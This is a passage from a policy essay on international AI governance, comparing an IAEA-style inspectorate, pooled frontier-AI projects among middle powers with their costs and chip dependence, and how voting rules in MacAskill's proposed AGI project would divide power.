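Some people think this order is right because the urgent task is to agree which kinds of AI nobody may build and to create a body like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, to check compliance. A new inspectorate would be much easier to set up than a merger of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders are rivals and whose shareholders would object. A joint laboratory that did not absorb these companies would only add another competitor.

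Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposing to halt dangerous advances until developers can proceed safely, while leaving people free to use the safe AI that already exists. By that reasoning, funding MacAskill's larger training runs would be a mistake.

Whether inspection would work depends partly on how closely AI resembles nuclear technology. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the two are very different. They have a strong point about models, which are easy to copy and emit no radiation for inspectors to detect. Belfield proposes inspecting the chips instead. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control, whereas for many of the steps in making AI chips there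 are only one to three companies. He also describes how an inspector could look for secret training runs by sending mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the inspector learns nothing else about what it is doing.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage argues that a body with access to the world's largest data centres would not by itself prevent international crises over AI. The IAEA, for example, had inspectors in Iran for years and published detailed figures on the country's enriched uranium, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 anyway. Inspectors can tell governments what a rival is doing, but governments still have to decide how to respond.

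An inspectorate would also not help a country whose main worry is losing access. Better inspection could even make orders like June's more common, because officials would have more evidence of what each model can do.

A joint project with a training limit would need inspectors from its first day. Without them, members could not know that nobody was secretly training above 10^27 FLOP, and MacAskill's treaty gives benefits only to outsiders who have verifiably stayed below the limit. Belfield's paper proposes an international AI agency as well as his partnership. The agency would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests of frontier models and later running trial audits of data centres. When the partnership sent copies of its weights to licensed operators in member countries, the agency could check that the operators did not copy the weights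 again or train them to do something dangerous.

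## Could countries outside the lead build a frontier project of their own?

MacAskill lists building a rival project among the threats that allies could make to get into an American one, but the threat works only if they could build it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in a November 2025 blueprint that they could. The blueprint's 29 authors include Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning. They call the middle powers "bridge powers".

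### The case for pooling

These countries start a long way behind. The blueprint puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the EU's at 5%. In October 2025, Epoch AI's database of large chip clusters, which the blueprint also uses, listed the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined.

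The case for trying anyway is that countries could train a model together and then each run it separately. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Ten countries that each trained their own model would pay for the writing ten times. If they trained one together, each could still print as many copies as its people needed. The members would share pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of general text. National companies could then adapt the shared model to their own languages, industries and customers.

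The cost of a frontier project is hard to estimate. The blueprint projects that the most expensive training run will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the largest chip cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028. According to a note, the method behind these figures is unreliable, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. The figures also cover only one run and one cluster, but a developer trains many models that it never sells and needs computing time for experiments between runs. The blueprint acknowledges this and says the infrastructure will need "tens of billions", but it doesn't give a total.

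According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, as listed from Google Scholar profiles, either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. A French researcher who has spent fifteen years at Google in California is one of the 87, so the group includes everyone who might have some reason to move, and far fewer are already available. Citations also favor researchers who publish, and the leading companies now publish little about how they train their best models. The blueprint notes that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of chips and data, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. Governments could not easily outbid Meta, so they would have to offer something else. The blueprint suggests good salaries together with a public mission and freedom from corporate secrecy.

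Its governance proposals are much less detailed. It recommends a few core sites, fewer than the number of members, so that enough good researchers work in the same place. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and either share the results equally or receive them in proportion to what they put in. Appointed managers would run the project without waiting for consensus, and the blueprint sets no voting rule. The founders would decide whether to license the finished models, run them centrally or publish them, though the blueprint assumes licensing as an illustration. This vagueness probably helped 29 people from many countries agree on a text, but it leaves the founding governments to settle almost everything they would argue about.

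### A CERN for AI and an Airbus for AI

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. The founders would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could later buy a lower tier of membership, which would give them less sensitive work and no vote. The laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

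Its legal form would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body in which the EU, governments and companies fund research together. EuroHPC, which buys Europe's public supercomputers, is a Joint Undertaking and already has members outside the EU. Governments could set one up more quickly than a treaty organisation like CERN, and it could pay competitive salaries. EuroHPC was also free to do so but chose restrictive hiring rules, a choice that Petropoulos and colleagues say an AI laboratory must avoid.

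A board with one political representative from each member state would have the final say. It would appoint the director, admit new members and approve major decisions on scaling up and releasing models. Votes could depend partly on investment. Major decisions could require a supermajority, and the European Commission could perhaps have a tie-breaking seat. Companies would advise but not vote, and the director would run the laboratory day to day. Unlike ITER's members, the governments could also suspend or expel a member that shared technology without permission.

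The laboratory would publish its early models, license the weights of more dangerous ones to vetted firms, and run the most dangerous ones itself. In early 2025 it may have seemed reasonable to expect some years of open publication. A laboratory that caught up with Fable 5 or Mythos 5 today would probably have to run its models itself from the start. Its members would then get API access to a system they didn't operate, though they would at least have a vote in how the laboratory ran it.

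*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments combine their existing efforts in a Public AI Company. It argues against a research consortium because that model has weak incentives to make a product and little access to capital. Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain would each name a national entity, which could be a company such as France's Mistral or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. The entities would share pre-training, compute, a brand and an API. Each would then adapt the model and run it at home, much as national airlines fly the same Airbus planes.

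The proposal leaves the legal form open. It could be a merger, a cooperative of the kind Visa once was, or a loose federation. The proposal has no total budget, but suggests starting with a few laboratories, a team of ten and about $150,000 of computing time to produce a first product in three months. The company would begin by serving other developers' open models, but the proposal doesn't promise open weights for its own. Tan and colleagues rule out permanent national quotas for who does which work, a useful lesson from Airbus and ITER. They also want milestones, and a plan for closing the company if it misses them.

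Starting small would at least test whether the national teams can work together. But a frontier model would cost vastly more than $150,000, and it might not attract customers. Tan and colleagues report that the chatbot from Mistral, a French company, had less than 4% of its home market in July 2025.

### What would it cost to do it properly?

Anton Leicht, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment and is normally sceptical of such projects, estimated in *The Moonshot* (2026) that the whole project would cost about $500 billion over four years. He made the estimate a few days after the June access order, and its separate items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

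| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips, installed in data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Winning over voters: cheaper electricity, dividends, payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Public supercomputers and rented chips to use in the meantime | $25 billion |
| Grid improvements, power plants and electricity | $13 billion |
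| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

He says he is no expert on data centres and hopes only to have the right order of magnitude. Two of the smaller items look wrong. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers paid $5–8 million a year each, but their pay would total at most $4.8 billion over four years. His $3 billion for electricity would run 5 gigawatts of data centres for only about a year, even at $68 per megawatt-hour, a low price for Europe. Correcting both would barely change the total, because chips account for more than half of it.

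Leicht based his estimate of 3 million chips on what one large American developer had already scheduled. It is about 38 times the number that Epoch AI counted in the G7 outside the United States, and the chips he has in mind, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, are faster than H100s. Petropoulos and colleagues cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company that came close to the frontier with modest resources, as evidence that a newcomer can do well with less. Leicht thinks people misread that example because the low costs they quote cover only the final training run. A developer also needs compute for experiments, later stages of training, and the AI agents that write most of its code. He is probably right, and the level of compute he used as a benchmark has already risen. Anthropic's $750 billion compute bill is larger than the budget for his whole project.

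Leicht names the EU, Canada and Australia as the project's likely members. He would invite Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts that they would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security. Some other countries could pay for access without getting full votes. The project would work like a private company, founded by perhaps seven exceptional researchers with pay packages in the hundreds of millions. Each government would appoint a minister-level "project czar" to deal with the founders, but the czars and their teams would stay out of technical work. Tan and colleagues would build on companies such as Mistral. Leicht would instead buy them and absorb their best teams without keeping their structures. He argues that top researchers won't join a continuation of firms they regard as having failed.

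Leicht expects Washington to try to persuade members to leave one at a time, for example by offering Britain data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. He proposes making it expensive to leave. Governments would own shares in the project, as they did in Airbus, and a member that withdrew early would lose its investment. If Canada had invested $30 billion by the second year, an American offer would have to be worth more to Canada than that sum plus whatever it still hoped to gain from the project.

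This penalty would be weak if the project were failing, because its shares would then be worth little and a government could easily write them off. Members of a successful project would lose valuable shares by leaving, but they would have little wish to leave. Leicht therefore also suggests that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form that a defector can't take back. He concedes that this would be politically difficult. Parliaments would have to give up control of several years' spending before anyone had trained a model.

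The money is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Spending $125 billion a year would take about half a percent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which is roughly $24 trillion. Governments have borrowed on that scale for pandemics and energy crises, but Leicht doesn't expect them to do so for a frontier AI project. He writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen", because cautious governments won't risk their finances on technology they still see as speculative.

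### What governments have paid for

Europe's new joint AI laboratory is far smaller than Leicht's project. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) reports that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. EFAI will combine public computing capacity with private investment in a new research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that it is a non-profit and that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and expects work to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

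EFAI appears to be the European Frontier AI Initiative, delayed and renamed. Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* described that plan as a public-private non-profit, like EFAI, that France, Germany and the Commission would launch together in the first quarter of 2026. The same article said that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets could train frontier models. EFAI has about a billion euros, but apparently to cover several years. Leicht's project would cost more than 400 times that amount.

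The only figure for EFAI's compute is 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the type of chip that AI developers use. It comes from Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news story, so it needs some caution. This amounts to about 11,400 chips running continuously, or just under half of Germany's Jupiter supercomputer.

That isn't enough to train a frontier model. If the chips were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, each would perform about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and the year's allowance would total about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27, so EFAI would need about seven years to train it, even if it ran no experiments. Newer chips might cut this to about three years. According to the same summary, the laboratory will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, so its founders may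 not be planning to compete on scale. Leicht calls this sort of research a long shot, since a developer with more chips and more researchers is more likely to find the new method first. He thinks it can be part of a portfolio but not the whole plan.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is an EU competition to train one large European model. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced it in February. In June, a week after the access order, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. EUROPA will publish its model, which is to cover all 24 official EU languages and have more than 400 billion parameters (weights). Size is a weak guide to a model's ability, and Chinese developers had already published larger models. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), the winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, equivalent to using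 the whole network for about nine days.

Much more public money is going into data centres. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for at least seven very large ones, called AI "gigafactories". Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) puts the public contribution at up to €10 billion, which the Commission hopes will attract another €20 billion from investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, found that only about €1 billion of this was committed. Bidding closed on 12 November.

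According to E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*, four smaller sites will have 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three larger ones 40,000 to 100,000 each, for a total of 220,000 to 600,000. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports at least 100,000 at every site, or at least 700,000 in total. Even 700,000 would be less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs, and a joint laboratory would presumably be only one of the customers. The Commission will pick the winners by early 2027, and they will have 18 months to build, so the sites should open in the second half of 2028. The Oxford blueprint relied on having five of them by 2027.

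Nineteen EU countries have also started a programme for industrial AI worth more than €10 billion, according to Krempl (2026), in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*. Adding all these sums together could easily count some money twice. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) found that the EU spreads its AI money over several budget lines and does not label it consistently.

Leicht treats Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha as a pair and lists them among the teams worth buying. The Canadian government promised Cohere C$240 million for compute in December 2024. At Leicht's price of nearly $100,000 for each installed chip, that would pay for fewer than 2,000 chips.

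| | Members | Legal form | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI (proposal) | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | EU Joint Undertaking | €30–35 billion over three years |
| Airbus for AI (proposal) | Ten or more middle powers, starting with two to four laboratories | Undecided | No total |
| Leicht's project (thought experiment) | EU, Canada, Australia, perhaps others | Company owned mostly by governments | About $500 billion over four years |
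| EFAI (launched December 2026) | Seven EU countries and the Commission | Public-private non-profit | Over €1 billion to start |

### American chips

All these projects would run on chips that American companies design. The Oxford blueprint mentions only in its notes that access to sufficient compute means, in practice, access to American GPUs. A government willing to cut its allies off from Fable 5 could also stop them from buying the chips they would need to build their own models. Export controls on chips would be easier to enforce than controls on models, because one American company dominates the chip market and officials already have the legal powers to restrict exports.

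Leicht gives several reasons why Washington might not cut off the project's chips. Nvidia wants many customers, and it has more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic does. Chips are not dangerous in themselves, so officials would see a reason to stop the project only if they believed it could succeed, and many wouldn't. If this were not enough, the members would threaten to withhold, in retaliation, the chipmaking machines, materials and, if South Korea joined, memory chips that Nvidia's suppliers need. Leicht calls this the "coercion shield". It would require less of Washington than the threats MacAskill considers, because the Americans would only have to keep selling chips as they do now.

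The shield has two problems. First, the members Leicht expects to join don't include Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, and without them the shield consists mostly of ASML. Second, an embargo in both directions would hurt the project sooner than it hurt American developers. They could carry on with the chips they have, while a project that had received 300,000 of its 3 million chips would be stuck. Nvidia's investors might panic much earlier, which is what Leicht is counting on. But he also expects the Americans to tolerate the project mainly because they don't take it seriously, and that protection would disappear as soon as the project started to work.

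In an embargo, the chips that had already arrived would keep running, so the project would be safest if it bought early. AI chips last about four years, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, so the project would have limited time to find another supplier. The Oxford blueprint says the members would need to invest in their own chipmaking alongside the project, but it doesn't include the cost.

The project would also depend on American models. AI agents already do much of the work inside leading laboratories, and a new laboratory would have none of its own at first. Leicht reports that Anthropic has limited the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier AI, and other companies could do the same. He budgets $3 billion to rent agents for the first 18 months, before the US government notices that the project might succeed. A Chinese open-weight model such as GLM 5.3 could do some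 of this work, and nobody could cut off access to it, but a coalition of democracies might not want to trust the code it writes.

### Is second place worth paying for?

Leicht thinks a project that got its chips but stayed six months or a year behind the Americans would be a waste of money. If the United States withholds its best models, a weaker model won't protect a country from someone who has a stronger one. If it doesn't, countries can buy the American models and spend their money on using them well. A follower could also find it harder to keep up over time, because companies often catch up by studying the answers of better models, and they can't study a model that its owner never releases. Anthropic and OpenAI both report holding back their strongest models, which suggests that this has started to happen.

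The Oxford paper seems less pessimistic about a project that falls short of the frontier. It says such a project would still train researchers, collect data, strengthen public services and give its members more weight in negotiations. It presents this as a cheap option, since the infrastructure would be useful even if AI progress stalled. But it agrees with Leicht on the main point, that only models competitive with the frontier would reduce the members' dependence.

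Neither view covers a temporary interruption like the one in June, when the Americans withdrew two of their models for less than three weeks. A country with its own slightly older model could get through such an interruption, or a longer one, without closing any services. But a government could get much the same protection by downloading an open-weight model and keeping it on its own machines.

The value of a project that trails the frontier is whatever it adds to the open models anyone can download for free. The Oxford blueprint argues that this is more than it seems. Open models come with licence terms (Meta's Llama, for example, prohibits most military uses), and security agencies may stop companies from publishing more capable ones. A government also can't be sure what a foreign developer trained a model to do. Leicht accepts some of this and thinks governments should encourage companies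 that trail the frontier, because they can offer secure access and adapt models to private data, but he doesn't think this justifies a large joint project. His view seems right, and the sums involved are closer to EFAI's billion than to his $500 billion.

### Would another competitor speed up the race?

Leicht's project would recruit largely from American laboratories. He calls this a "basically somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage, because researchers take their employers' methods with them. The project would add another developer near the frontier and another place from which someone could steal those methods. People who think too many companies are already racing to build more capable AI have good reason to object.

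The Oxford blueprint replies that a public project could start a "race to the top". If the best researchers prefer to work somewhere careful and accountable, companies would have to become more careful to keep them. The project would also not have to please shareholders. The Centre for Future Generations similarly argues that a non-profit structure would protect the European Frontier AI Initiative from pressure to "release or perish".

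Anthropic has long argued that a careful laboratory at the frontier would push its rivals to behave better. Its presence may have helped spread some safety practices, but it hasn't slowed anyone down. A public laboratory might not escape commercial pressure for long either. Leicht thinks a frontier model keeps its value for only about three months, so the project would need constant income to train the next one. He expects governments to become its first customers and perhaps to protect it from American competition at home. Its managers would then have sales targets and competitors, much as Anthropic's do.

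The objection that such a project would intensify the race is fairly weak in the short run, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already racing one another and would hardly notice a laboratory two years behind. It would be stronger if the project caught up, particularly if the leading developers were trying to agree on a slowdown. Hassabis's proposed American standards body could coordinate companies that sell in the United States, but it would have much less influence over a laboratory that seven or more foreign governments had funded to avoid depending on American decisions.

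### Access deals or dependence?

Leicht prefers that middle powers negotiate for access to American models. They would sign agreements with the United States and its companies, attract American data centres, and become good enough at using AI that American firms would lose a lot of money by cutting them off. This would cost far less than $500 billion, and everyone would get better models sooner.

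Critics think this only makes dependence more comfortable. The Oxford blueprint warns that a supplier could copy sensitive data, raise prices or withhold its best models once customers relied on them. Its main concern is public services, because citizens can't switch to another tax office the way a company can switch suppliers. Tan and colleagues write that countries accepting offers such as OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments set up AI infrastructure, are putting their "faith" in a sales pitch. McNeil quotes a Commission report from June that says reliance on American cloud and AI providers carries "risks to service continuity".

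The dispute is partly about whether the United States would keep its commitments. Anthropic's foreign customers had contracts in June, and the order overrode them. An agreement between governments would be somewhat stronger, because breaking it would damage diplomatic relations. Leicht believes that the Americans hadn't seriously considered the effect on their allies, which suggests that a duty to consult them first could have prevented much of the trouble, though it would not prevent a deliberate cut-off. Leicht himself says that no economic incentive truly binds the present administration, and that under access deals the rest of the world would never fully control its own fate.

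Governments could sign access deals and also pay for a modest laboratory, and many will probably do both, but they can't use the same bargaining power for each. Leicht points out that his coercion shield would use up the allies' leverage over the chip supply chain, which they could otherwise use to secure access. For example, if the Dutch government threatened to stop ASML's exports in order to keep Nvidia's chips flowing to a European laboratory, it could hardly offer those same exports in return for guaranteed use of the next Claude or GPT model.

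## How would votes be divided, and when do they restrain the largest member?

A middle power will get some share of the votes whether it joins an American-led project or helps to found one without the Americans, but that share is a poor guide to its influence. From 1958 to 1973, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community. A weighted decision needed 12 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other members in favour had exactly 11. They never could, because each of the other five members had either two or four votes. Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, mentions this as a well-known case of a member with votes and no power.

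### Measuring power

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member can change the result of a vote. It is calculated from every combination of members with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is critical to a combination if the proposal would fail without its votes. A member's index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

Suppose a project has three members: A with 52 votes, B with 25 and C with 23.

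| Votes needed | Combinations that pass | A's power | B's power | C's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | A; A+B; A+C; A+B+C | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two thirds | A+B; A+C; A+B+C | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| All | A+B+C | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Under a simple majority, A can pass a proposal alone, so the votes of B and C cannot change the result. Under a two-thirds rule, A needs either B or C, which gives three winning combinations: A+B, A+C and A+B+C. A member is critical to a combination if the proposal would fail without it. A is critical to all three, B only to A+B, and C only to A+C. A therefore holds three of the five critical positions, and B holds one, the same as C, despite having two more votes.

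Raising the voting threshold weakens A, but it also makes decisions rarer. Of the eight possible combinations of yes and no votes, four pass a proposal under a simple majority, three under two thirds and one under unanimity.

The index also combines two powers that the sociologist James Coleman separated and that Leech uses to study the IMF. The power to prevent action is how often a member could block a proposal that would otherwise pass, and the power to initiate action is how often it could rescue one that would otherwise fail. Under the two-thirds rule, A can block every proposal but can rescue only three of the five failing combinations. Under unanimity, A can still block every proposal but can rescue only one of the seven failing combinations.

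These measures treat every combination of votes as equally likely, which is unrealistic because Britain and Canada vote together more often than Britain and China. Leech defends them as tools for designing a constitution, not for predicting votes. He also argues that they matter even in bodies that rarely vote, because members bargain knowing who would win a vote.

### The votes in MacAskill's project

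In MacAskill's plan, votes are proportional to equity. The United States gets 52%, the other eight founders together get 15%, countries in good standing (those that keep the project's rules) get 10%, and later buyers get 23%. He does not work out which groups could win or block a vote, so the totals below are calculated from his shares.

On ordinary decisions, the United States is A in the first row of the table. Its 52 votes always win, so the other 48 have no power even when cast together.

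Major decisions need two thirds of the vote, or 66.7 points, so the United States, with 52, needs another 14.7. Its eight closest partners can't block a proposal on their own. If all eight vote no and everyone else sides with the United States, the proposal passes with 85 points. Blocking takes more than 33.3 points, and the eight would have only 25 even if every state in good standing joined them. They can stop the United States only with help from whoever buys the last 23 points.

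The tenth that MacAskill reserves for states in good standing resembles Luxembourg's vote. If those states vote as a group, they can never change the outcome. The United States plus their 10 points makes 62, which isn't enough, while the United States plus either the eight founders (67) or the later buyers (75) passes without them. They may not even have votes, because the draft treaty that Forethought published lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

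Companies can also buy equity, but their shares carry no vote, and neither do unsold shares. These non-voting shares increase the American percentage of the total vote.

| Who votes, besides the nine founders | Points that vote | American share |
|---|---|---|
| States in good standing, and countries that bought all 23 points | 100 | 52.0% |
| Countries that bought all 23 points | 90 | 57.8% |
| States in good standing | 77 | 67.5% |
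| Nobody | 67 | 77.6% |

The United States alone has at least two thirds of the votes whenever 22 or more points are unsold or non-voting. It would therefore start with full control of major decisions, because nobody would yet have bought any of the 23 points for sale. It would keep that control until other countries had bought more than one point if states in good standing vote, or more than 11 if they don't.

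The United States could also make its two-thirds majority last. Under the draft treaty, the founders would need a two-thirds vote to turn away a country that wanted to buy in and accepted the rules. As long as the United States held two thirds of the votes by itself, it could turn away every such country and sell the shares to companies. It could also amend the treaty, which takes the same majority.

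This assumes that the two thirds is a share of the votes members can cast. If it is a share of all equity, sold or not, a decision needs 66.7 points. With the 23 points not voted, the United States and the states in good standing have only 62, so the eight founders can block by voting together. If the states in good standing don't vote either, the United States needs 14.7 of the founders' 15 points, and any founder with more than a third of a point has a veto. MacAskill doesn't specify which total he means. Negotiators could easily leave this to the lawyers, but it decides whether the allies have a veto.

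### The rule that does the restraining

In his summary of the plan, MacAskill also requires at least two thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, with one vote each. Six of the nine must agree, so any four can block a decision. The United States therefore needs the support of at least five of its eight partners, however much equity it holds.

Without this rule, the United States would have 100% of the power over major decisions on the first day, as measured by the Banzhaf index. With it, the American share falls to about 25% and each partner has about 9%. The United States keeps its veto, because the other members can never reach two thirds without it, but it can no longer act alone. Its eight partners are four intelligence allies and four chip suppliers. Either group can block a decision if its members vote together, so the United States would need the support of at least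 one country from each.

The rule is especially valuable to the smallest founders. If the eight divided their 15 points in the same proportions as their IMF votes, New Zealand would get about 0.2 points. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment sit on the project's board, so New Zealand would have no seat, but it could still cast the fourth vote needed to stop a release.

But MacAskill left the rule out of the draft treaty, probably by mistake, so the draft requires only two thirds of the vote share. A government that used it as a starting text might not notice that the founders would have no reliable way to restrain the United States, because 52% seems well short of two thirds.

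Even with the rule, the allies would get less than they might expect. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the aim as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States runs the project from day to day. MacAskill's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026) defends the shares by assuming that the project needs the United States and that the United States would accept no less. That is a reasonable guess about American politics. But the founders' rule would take far more power from the United States than cutting its equity from 52% to, say, 45%, and negotiators might find the rule easier to get accepted because the US share would stay above half.

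### One vote each

The simplest alternative is one vote per country, as at CERN. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), powerful states have usually accepted equal votes when little was at stake. They joined the UN General Assembly, where poorer countries can easily outvote them, after making sure its resolutions would not be binding. They joined GATT, the postwar trade agreement, because it was mainly a negotiating forum and easy to leave.

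The International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, gives each country one vote but divides its council into four chambers: large consumers of the minerals, large investors in mining, exporters, and developing countries. A substantive decision needs two thirds of the whole council, and a majority in any one chamber can block it. This protects investors quite well, but the United States wanted weighted votes and never joined. An AGI project with equal votes would probably lose the United States for the same reason, and with it the owner of most of the AI computers.

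A project without the United States would have more room for equal votes, since no partner would be much larger than the rest. It could also use weighted votes. Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which began work in 2016, with roughly 3% and 1% of its votes. Governments may be less willing to accept such small shares in an AI project, because the worst outcome for a bank is a bad loan.

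### The IMF's 85% rule

The IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble, weights votes mainly by members' financial contributions and requires 85% of the vote for its most important decisions. The United States has 16.49%, enough to block those decisions alone. In 1969 the members raised the threshold from 80% to 85% so that the United States could reduce its contribution and keep its veto.

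A veto, however, lets a member block decisions but not pass them. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculates that the United States has 23.26% of the power over ordinary IMF decisions, which is more than its share of the votes. On decisions that need 85% of the votes, it has 2.91% of the power, the same as Japan, China and Germany each have. Its share is low because an 85% rule makes nearly every large member critical to passing a decision. Japan, Germany and France together have 15.48% of the votes, so they can also block these decisions.

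Using 1999 votes, Leech calculated that if IMF decisions needed 65% of the vote, the United States could defeat 99.8% of winning combinations of votes by changing its own, but could make only 11% of losing combinations win. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the negotiations, warned the Americans in 1943 that a high threshold would restrict the changes they wanted as much as it protected them from those they didn't. Leech concludes that the United States would have more influence if the IMF decided everything by simple majority.

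The warning applies to any AGI project whose leader wants to move quickly. But a leader satisfied with the status quo loses little from a high voting threshold, and a country with the best models and most of the compute might well be satisfied.

MacAskill's shares are so lopsided that even the IMF's 85% threshold would not quite give the eight partners a veto if all 100 points carried votes, because the United States and everyone else outside the eight would hold exactly 85. If the last 23 points carried no votes, the eight would have 19.5% of the votes and could block a decision.

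IMF shares are also very hard to change. China's economy has outgrown its share of the votes. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* reported that applying the formula members last used in 2010 would raise China's share by more than seven points and lower the United States' share by about 2.5 points, ending its veto. Such a change needs 85% of the votes, so the United States can block it. The IMF's guiding principles also tell members to avoid "excessive change" in any country's share in a single review. A country that accepts a poor share of an AGI project in the hope of a better one later should expect similar obstacles.

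### The EU's double majority

In most areas, the EU's member governments pass a law if 55% of the states (at least 15 of 27) agree and those states contain 65% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the population, so without a further rule those three could block any law. The EU therefore requires a blocking group to include at least four states.

MacAskill's summary has the same basic structure as the EU rule, with equity in place of population. The EU version would be much harder on the United States, which has about 45% of the nine founders' population. It could stop the others from reaching 65%, but under the four-state rule it would still need three partners to block a decision, and it would need four to pass one. Washington would be very unlikely to accept this for a technology it leads. MacAskill's rule leaves the American veto in place and removes only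 the power to act alone, which seems the most that allies could hope for.

Petróczy notes that Rapkin and Strand proposed a double majority for the IMF in 2006 to balance the equality of states against their economic weight, but the IMF has not adopted one. Once an institution is running, adding a rule that counts members equally takes power from members who must agree to the change, so the founders of an AGI project should write the rule into the treaty at the start.

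### Which decisions need a high bar?

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off, because a high threshold makes decisions slow and hard to reach, while a low one lets the winners exploit the losers. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes 2014) finds every major voting system unsatisfactory, which they think is because the problem is hard, not because great powers are selfish. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought, so that ten votes cost 100 times as much as one. This lets members show how strongly they feel, but in an AGI project the richest member could buy the most votes and would also be the one that most needed restraining.

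For AI, it also matters what happens when members fail to agree. MacAskill specifies the voting thresholds but mostly doesn't say what follows if they aren't met, so the last column is a guess at the most likely result.

| Decision | Threshold in the draft treaty | Likely result of a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the contracted company | Two thirds | The project can't start |
| Limits on the values the model is trained to follow | Two thirds | The company's own version stands |
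| Deploying a model | Two thirds | The model stays inside the project |
| Releasing the weights | Two thirds | The weights stay secret |
| Starting a training run | Simple majority | None, since the United States wins any vote |
| Pausing a training run | Simple majority | None, since the United States wins any vote |

The case for a high voting threshold is strongest for releasing the weights, because nobody can undo a release. Delaying one does relatively little harm, and members can vote again the following month.

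Decisions about the model's values need more than a simple majority. MacAskill wants the treaty to prevent a model from being loyal to any one country or person, and members with a majority could quietly rewrite the model's instructions to favour themselves. But if members block every proposed text, the contracted company will write its own. The founders could avoid this by agreeing on a first text before they sign and keeping it in force whenever later votes deadlock.

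Deployment is harder. Leicht thinks a frontier model keeps its value for about three months, so a six-week argument would use up half that time. To protect their income, members would be tempted to approve models without much scrutiny. "Deployment" also needs a definition. If it means selling to the public, a project could use a dangerous model in its own research for a year without asking anybody, as Anthropic and OpenAI can do now. A high voting threshold should apply to internal use as well, at least once a model is good enough to speed up AI research.

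Of the decisions that MacAskill lists as needing more than a simple majority, the choice of which company to contract is the one members could most reasonably make by simple majority if they wanted to get started, since a deadlock means no project. But the choice is very hard to reverse, and each government with a national champion will care about it, so MacAskill is probably right to include it.

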